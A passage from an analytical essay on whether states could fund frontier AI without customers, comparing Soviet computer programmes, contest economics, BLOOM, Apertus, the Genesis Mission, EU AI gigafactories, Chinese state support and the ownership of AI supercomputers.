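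Soviet institutes had designed several incompatible families of computer, each with little software. Factories met their targets by delivering machines, whether or not buyers could use them. In December 1967 the government ordered a common family of computers to replace the existing ones, and by the end of 1969 the responsible ministry had decided to copy IBM's System/360. Sergei Lebedev, the designer of the BESM-6, was among those who objected.

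The Soviet ministry had a good argument for copying IBM's System/360. The machine came with a huge stock of programs, and thousands of American businesses had already shown that it was useful, so the ministry could rely on the judgement of IBM's customers. But copying meant delay. IBM delivered its first System/360 in 1965, and the Soviet versions entered production in 1972, when IBM was already selling the successor. In 1986 the United States had about 1.3 million mainframes and minicomputers, and the Soviet Union had about 10,000.

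Kornai's idea explains the neglected users well, but it explains the choice to copy less well. Chulkov (2014), in *Innovation in centralized organizations*, suggests looking at how projects get approved. Suppose a reviewer backs 70 per cent of good ideas and 30 per cent of bad ones. If two such reviewers in a ministry must both approve a project, 49 per cent of good ideas and 9 per cent of bad ones go ahead. If a project needs only one of two independent investors, 91 per cent of good ideas and 51 per cent of bad ones go ahead. The ministry wastes less money on failures but misses far more good ideas. Such a system would be expected to prefer copying a proven machine.

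The same state built an atomic bomb by 1949, closely following an American design that spies had supplied, and put the first person in space in 1961. Soft budgets therefore did not prevent success where the goal was clear and the leadership cared. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* reports that Soviet leaders had traditionally concentrated scarce resources on a few high-priority projects, and were coming to see that this could not modernize the whole economy or even keep meeting the needs of military industry. A frontier model depends on chips, power stations, software and many kinds of data, so a priority programme may not be able to isolate it from the rest of the economy the way it could a bomb.

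### Rival states and rival companies

Companies hurry because they lose customers when they fall behind. OpenAI's sales stalled within months when programmers preferred another company's models. States have more to fear from falling behind, but they get less frequent and less reliable evidence that it is happening.

A standard economic model of contests suggests that having few rivals need not reduce a competitor's effort. In the model, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Five companies would each spend 16 per cent of the prize's value, while two states would each spend 25 per cent. A state may also value the prize more, since military superiority is worth a great deal to it even if nobody would buy it as a product. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research that finds a similar effect among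 AI companies, which invest exceptionally large sums despite great uncertainty because they are competing for future profits.

The model assumes that rivals know they are in a race. Scientists urged the American government to pursue the bomb because they feared a German one, but Germany had decided in 1942 against a full industrial effort. American investigators found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944, and the project continued, testing its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Secrecy had created more urgency than the facts justified, and it could equally hide a rival's real progress until it was too late to respond. AI companies, by contrast, can test each other's models on the day of release.

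Fear between states also comes and goes. The Soviet Union's first satellite and first astronaut alarmed Americans enough that they paid for Apollo. President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but when oil prices fell in the 1980s, so did energy research budgets.

Even an alarmed government can be slow to spend. American agencies normally begin preparing a budget about 18 months before they can spend the money. Over that time, a company that triples its compute spending every year would reach about five times its starting level. War can remove the delay. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the Manhattan Project what amounted to a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about it, but this also removed most of the outside scrutiny that might have held it to a budget.

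### Four designs

"State programme" can mean several arrangements, which differ mainly in how much contact they keep with customers.

| Design | Revenue loop | Financing loop | Data loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed state laboratory | none | none | staff and officials only |
| State buys from private companies | kept, with the state as an extra customer | kept | kept |
| State-owned company with customers | kept | partly, if it borrows or sells some shares | kept |
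| Private laboratory taken over | kept only if sales continue | mostly lost | old records kept, new ones only if sales continue |

**A closed state laboratory** is easiest to justify where secrecy matters most. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that the stakes are too high to let this continue. A closed laboratory could guard its work more tightly and hire experts to make the corrections that users would otherwise supply. It could also compare its models with commercial ones, unless the government had closed or absorbed the companies to get their chips. The Manhattan Project was less isolated than this design, since the chemical company DuPont built and ran its plutonium plant.

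**A state that buys from companies** keeps every part of the loop and can strengthen it. If a government spent $10 billion a year with Anthropic, the company's sales would rise by about 12 per cent from their October 2026 rate. If the loop gain were 0.58, as in the earlier example, and the research budget grew in proportion to sales, that budget could eventually rise by nearly 30 per cent. But Anthropic was short of chips that autumn, so a large new order might at first only have displaced other customers. A government could also guarantee a laboratory's debts, as Broadcom does for Anthropic. That would bring back Kornai's problem, because lenders with a government guarantee have little reason to check whether the laboratory is spending well. Under either arrangement, the company still decides what to build.

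**A state-owned company with customers** combines public money with a market test. Airbus, which European governments supported with loans repayable from sales, comes close, because it had to persuade airlines that were free to buy from Boeing. It won no new orders for well over a year in the mid-1970s, and private investors might have given up. The governments kept paying, and in 1978 the American carrier Eastern Air Lines placed a large order. The soft budget saved a good product, although the governments could not have known in 1976 that it would. A state-owned AI company would face an extra difficulty abroad, because foreign businesses might not want to send their data to another government.

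**A private laboratory under state control** would start with a working frontier model, experienced staff and years of user records. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that fear of China will lead Washington to ask "somewhere around 26/27" whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* finds the premises believable, including that AI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that the state must therefore take over the research. Governments have often been content to buy important weapons from private firms.

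Running such a laboratory would be affordable. If the government took over Anthropic and stopped all sales, it would owe about $70.7 billion under the company's contracts in the year to September 2027. Other costs, at their recent rate, would add $23 billion. The total of about $94 billion is roughly 0.3 per cent of GDP, a smaller share than the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Buying the company would cost much more, since investors valued it at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares. That is almost twelve times an annual budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project's.

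The government might instead take control of a laboratory without taking ownership, as it did with the railways from December 1917 to March 1920. It ran the trains, gave war traffic priority, kept carrying paying customers and paid the owners a rent based on their earlier income. An AI laboratory under similar control could keep its revenue and data loops while the state decided who got the chips first. The financing loop would probably still suffer, and not only at that laboratory, because investors in every other one would have to allow for the chance that theirs was next. Many of the researchers also hold shares, and they could leave.

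## What state-funded AI programmes have achieved

No government has yet taken over a leading AI laboratory or run one of its own on a comparable budget. Governments have paid for smaller things, such as language models trained on scientific supercomputers, grants for researchers who use companies' models, and capacity in data centres not yet built. China's government has gone further, but mostly by supporting private firms.

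### Models trained on public machines

In 2022 the BigScience Workshop, a group of more than a thousand mostly volunteer researchers, trained the language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French state provides for scientists. French research bodies gave the project computing time worth about €3 million. *BLOOM* (2022) also credits Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with providing storage and some of the compute. The model had 176 billion parameters, almost the same as GPT-3, and could write in 46 languages. Anyone could download it, and most of those who did were researchers.

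Training BLOOM on 366 billion tokens of text took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, assuming roughly six operations per parameter per token. That was slightly more than GPT-3 had used two years earlier, and BLOOM performed about as well in English as the original GPT-3. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about a month after BLOOM's training ended, using about 50 times as much compute as BLOOM.

BigScience lasted about a year. Its closest successor, BigCode, was a joint project of Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. BigCode trained its StarCoder programming model in 2023 on Hugging Face's own chips, whereas BigScience had used a public machine.

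Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, was a much larger effort. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which granted time on its Alps supercomputer, according to *Apertus* (2025). The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. That works out at 6.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, 16 times as many as for BLOOM. Renting the chips commercially would have cost roughly $7–13 million.

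Alps was built for scientific simulations, and its engineers had to adapt it to train language models. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes storage that was too slow and a network that became unstable when thousands of chips worked on one job. Solving such problems benefits every later run, so a public centre that trains one large model every few years gets less out of the effort than a commercial laboratory, which trains more often.

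Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released 14 months before Apertus, is a good comparison because it has the same number of parameters and was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Before post-training, Apertus scored 67.5 per cent on its team's set of general language tests, and Llama scored 67.3. So a public team got about as much general ability out of its compute as Meta had, though it could also use what others had published in the meantime. Apertus was weaker in mathematics and programming. Some of that weakness came from the team's decision to use only openly available data and leave out websites that object to AI training.

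The best models of 2025 were far ahead. Epoch AI's middle estimates for GPT-4.5 imply about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, again some 50 times as many as the public model. Two projects in different countries are too few to establish a trend, but across them public compute grew about as fast as OpenAI's between 2022 and 2025, without any sales to pay for it, though not fast enough to close the gap.

Abu Dhabi came closer for a time. In September 2023 its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, trained on chips rented from Amazon. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of GPT-4's total, and the model was one of the best open models of its day. The largest of the institute's 2025 Falcon-H1 models was smaller and was trained on more text, and it used almost exactly the same compute. Abu Dhabi had plenty of money for AI, but it was putting much of the new money into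 companies that already had customers. MGX, an investment fund backed by its government, bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, which leads it, is building a platform that gives scientists data, computing power and AI tools. The mission trains specialized scientific models and has no plan to build a general model that would compete with Claude or GPT.

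The order provided no money. According to the AIP, a federation of physics societies, a budget law passed that July had set aside $150 million for AI at the Department of Energy and $115 million at the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reports that the first awards, in December 2025, came to more than $320 million. In March 2026 the department offered another $293 million for research teams. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger awards, announced in October and worth $159 million in total, including a digital copy of an experimental fusion device and a system for designing chips that survive radiation. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The October awards may have come out of the March money. If not,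 the three sums total about $770 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute each week in the third quarter of 2026.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a much larger figure. That figure covers contributions from more than 15 agencies, including datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so it is not a $5 billion AI budget.

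By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). These are mostly measures of activity, and the projects are too new to tell whether they have made science more productive.

The mission depends on companies for its most capable models. OpenAI set out its part in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026):

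- $4 million of access to its programming agent, Codex, for about 2,000 researchers, or $2,000 each
- $3 million of model use for two large projects, one of them a search for better superconductors
- up to $10 million of model use for researchers who spend $2.5 million, which amounts to a discount of 75 per cent

OpenAI's models run on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Google DeepMind has opened its scientific tools to all 17 of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*. Anthropic has also joined the Genesis Mission.

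Companies have pledged more than the government has awarded. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that 11 firms promised $2.4 billion in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Most of this is credit for their own products, which costs them less than its face value. If delivering a dollar's worth of model use costs 15 cents, as Anthropic's accounts suggest, a company would spend $30 million to provide $200 million of credit.

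The companies also benefit from the mission. More than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories tried OpenAI's models on problems from their own fields and gave the company structured feedback, which it can use to improve its next model. Such experts are expensive to hire, and the government brought them together. Researchers who get used to discounted tools may also become paying customers. The mission has so far contributed to the companies' feedback loops without creating one for the state.

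### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union plans to help pay for up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The plan offers €10 billion ($11.4 billion) of public money, and the EU hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The EU itself would contribute up to €500 million for each of four sites and up to €1 billion for each of three larger ones (eWeek, *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*). That comes to at most €5 billion, so national governments would have to provide the rest of the public money.

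The money will buy computing time. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, calls the public sector an "anchor customer" in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Industry will build and run the gigafactories and sell the remaining capacity to companies and researchers. The American government played a similar role in the early market for integrated circuits, but the EU is buying an input to AI models rather than a model. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the arrangement as guaranteed demand for sites that would cost at least €4–5 billion each.

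Progress on the EU's AI gigafactories has been slow. Only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened in July (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), and most of the public money has to come from the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. Nobody had bid by 22 October, and the EU moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December (Economía Digital, 2026, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*). Bidders for large contracts usually wait until the last days, so the lack of early bids does not mean that industry had no interest. In November, five firms, including Nokia and the Swedish telecoms company Telia, announced a joint Nordic and Baltic bid (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

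In early November the EU postponed one of the tender's two parts again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the delay was to give member states time to finish their national budget procedures. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more than ninefold in the year before that announcement.

The winners are supposed to start operating within 18 months of selection, so the first sites might open in the second half of 2028. Seven sites would have a total of 700,000 chips, which would still be American. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the sites' combined capacity would be about what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Europe would reach that capacity nearly three years later and divide it among thousands of users.

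### China

China's government supports AI at almost every stage, but private companies trained the country's best-known models, including Kimi, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM. State laboratories once trained models closer to the state of the art. In 2021 the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The state also helped to train people behind the private models. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao project, had helped to found Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, later founded Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. By July 2025 another state-backed institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was building its scientific model Intern-S1 on top of Alibaba's Qwen.

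Public money reaches the companies through investments and subsidies. The central government set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in early 2025. That March, state-backed investors in three cities put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Z.ai, nearly six times its sales for the previous year. State investors also supplied about $4.3 billion of DeepSeek's latest funding round. Shanghai offered developers 600 million yuan in computing vouchers.

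The state also tries to create customers. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. If ministries and state firms meet such targets by buying from Chinese developers, the developers get revenue and, in some cases, records of use. But a factory manager who installs an agent to meet a target may not care whether it works, so the developer learns less from these sales than from sales to customers who choose freely.

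Sales pay for only part of the frontier work. According to their listing documents, Z.ai had sales of about $43 million in 2024 and MiniMax about $31 million, and each spent about five times its sales on research compute that year. Investors covered the difference. In January 2026, the two companies' Hong Kong share listings raised almost $1.2 billion, enough for more than three years of research compute at the 2024 rate. Alibaba can draw on money from its older businesses, as Google does. In February 2025 it promised 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. An average year of that plan is about twice the size of the whole national AI fund.

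The Chinese state has a much larger share of AI spending than of frontier AI research. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year, with up to 400 billion, more than half, coming from government and 170 billion from internet companies. But local governments had built many data centres where land and power were cheap, with little idea of who would use them. Chinese press reports in early 2025 said that as much as 80 per cent of newly built capacity was idle, though that figure may be too high.

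No published accounts give the Chinese state's exact share of the work on leading language models. The evidence suggests that the state directs very little of that work but pays for a substantial minority of it, as an investor and by providing cheap computing. China is a poor test of whether a state programme could do without customers, because its leading developers have customers and the government is trying to find more for them.

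### Who owns the largest AI computers

Ownership of large AI computers has changed quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) adds up the performance of the machines in its dataset by type of owner. It counts machines owned by governments and universities as public, and private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government as mixed.

| Owner | Share of performance, 2019 | Share of performance, 2025 |
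|---|---|---|
| Companies | less than 40% | about 80% |
| Governments and universities | about 60% | about 15% |

Public capacity grew even as its share of total performance fell from 60 to 15 per cent. If it had stayed flat, a fourfold rise in the total would have produced that fall, and the total rose by far more. Over the six years, private capacity grew by a factor about eight times as large as public capacity did. Pilz and colleagues think the shift may have been even larger, because companies are less likely than governments to publish details of their machines. Their dataset covers only an estimated 10–20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance.

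Governments can also use more machines than they own by renting private ones, but they have to compete with customers who may pay more.

Spending since early 2025 has probably reduced the public share further. The capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 was about 64 times the public money on offer for Europe's gigafactories.

### Why the budgets are small

The table compares the programmes with Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $107 million a day.

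| Programme | Public money | How long it would pay for Anthropic's compute | Result by December 2026 | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | about €3m of chip time | 40 minutes | open model, about level with GPT-3 | mostly researchers |
| Apertus | chip time worth $7–13m | 2–3 hours | open model, near Llama 3.1 70B on general tests | researchers, Swiss businesses |
| Genesis Mission | up to $770m in awards | 1 week | 297 projects, one new supercomputer | scientists |
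| EU gigafactories | $11.4bn on offer | 3½ months | none built | none yet |

Programmes this small can't show what a government could do with $50 billion or $100 billion a year. Apertus is good evidence that public researchers can carry out a large training run competently. We can learn little from it about whether they could lead the field, because a grant for one big run leaves little compute for the experiments that use most of a leading laboratory's research compute.

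The Genesis Mission suggests that the lack of customers does hold budgets down. Its $293 million offer drew more than 5,000 submissions, and the Department of Energy chose 278 projects in July. A company with that much unmet demand could have raised its prices or used the demand to secure loans from investors, but the mission's director, Darío Gil, had to ask Congress for money. The White House had requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in 2027, and both chambers refused, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow at most $467.8 million for Genesis work. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was making good progress but was "limited by funding". Commercial laboratories can usually grow without taking money from other research, but Gil has had to deny reports that the department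 was doing this to pay for the mission, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

However, Safe Superintelligence, which also has no customers, has raised about nine times as much as the Genesis awards. The gigafactories are meant to have paying customers, but their timetable still depends on national budgets. Companies' success also gives governments a reason to spend less on their own models. A national laboratory that can get a frontier model at a 75 per cent discount would find it hard to justify spending billions to train a worse one.

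The programmes also had modest aims. BLOOM's makers wanted an open model in many languages, and Genesis is meant to help scientists. Their budgets began small mainly because nobody was trying to overtake OpenAI. The lack of customers better explains why BLOOM later had no publicly funded successor and why strong demand for Genesis grants did not lead to a larger appropriation. Congress refused $1.2 billion for an office that supports science, but it has not voted on a request for $100 billion to build the world's best model, and it might approve one if it feared a rival state.
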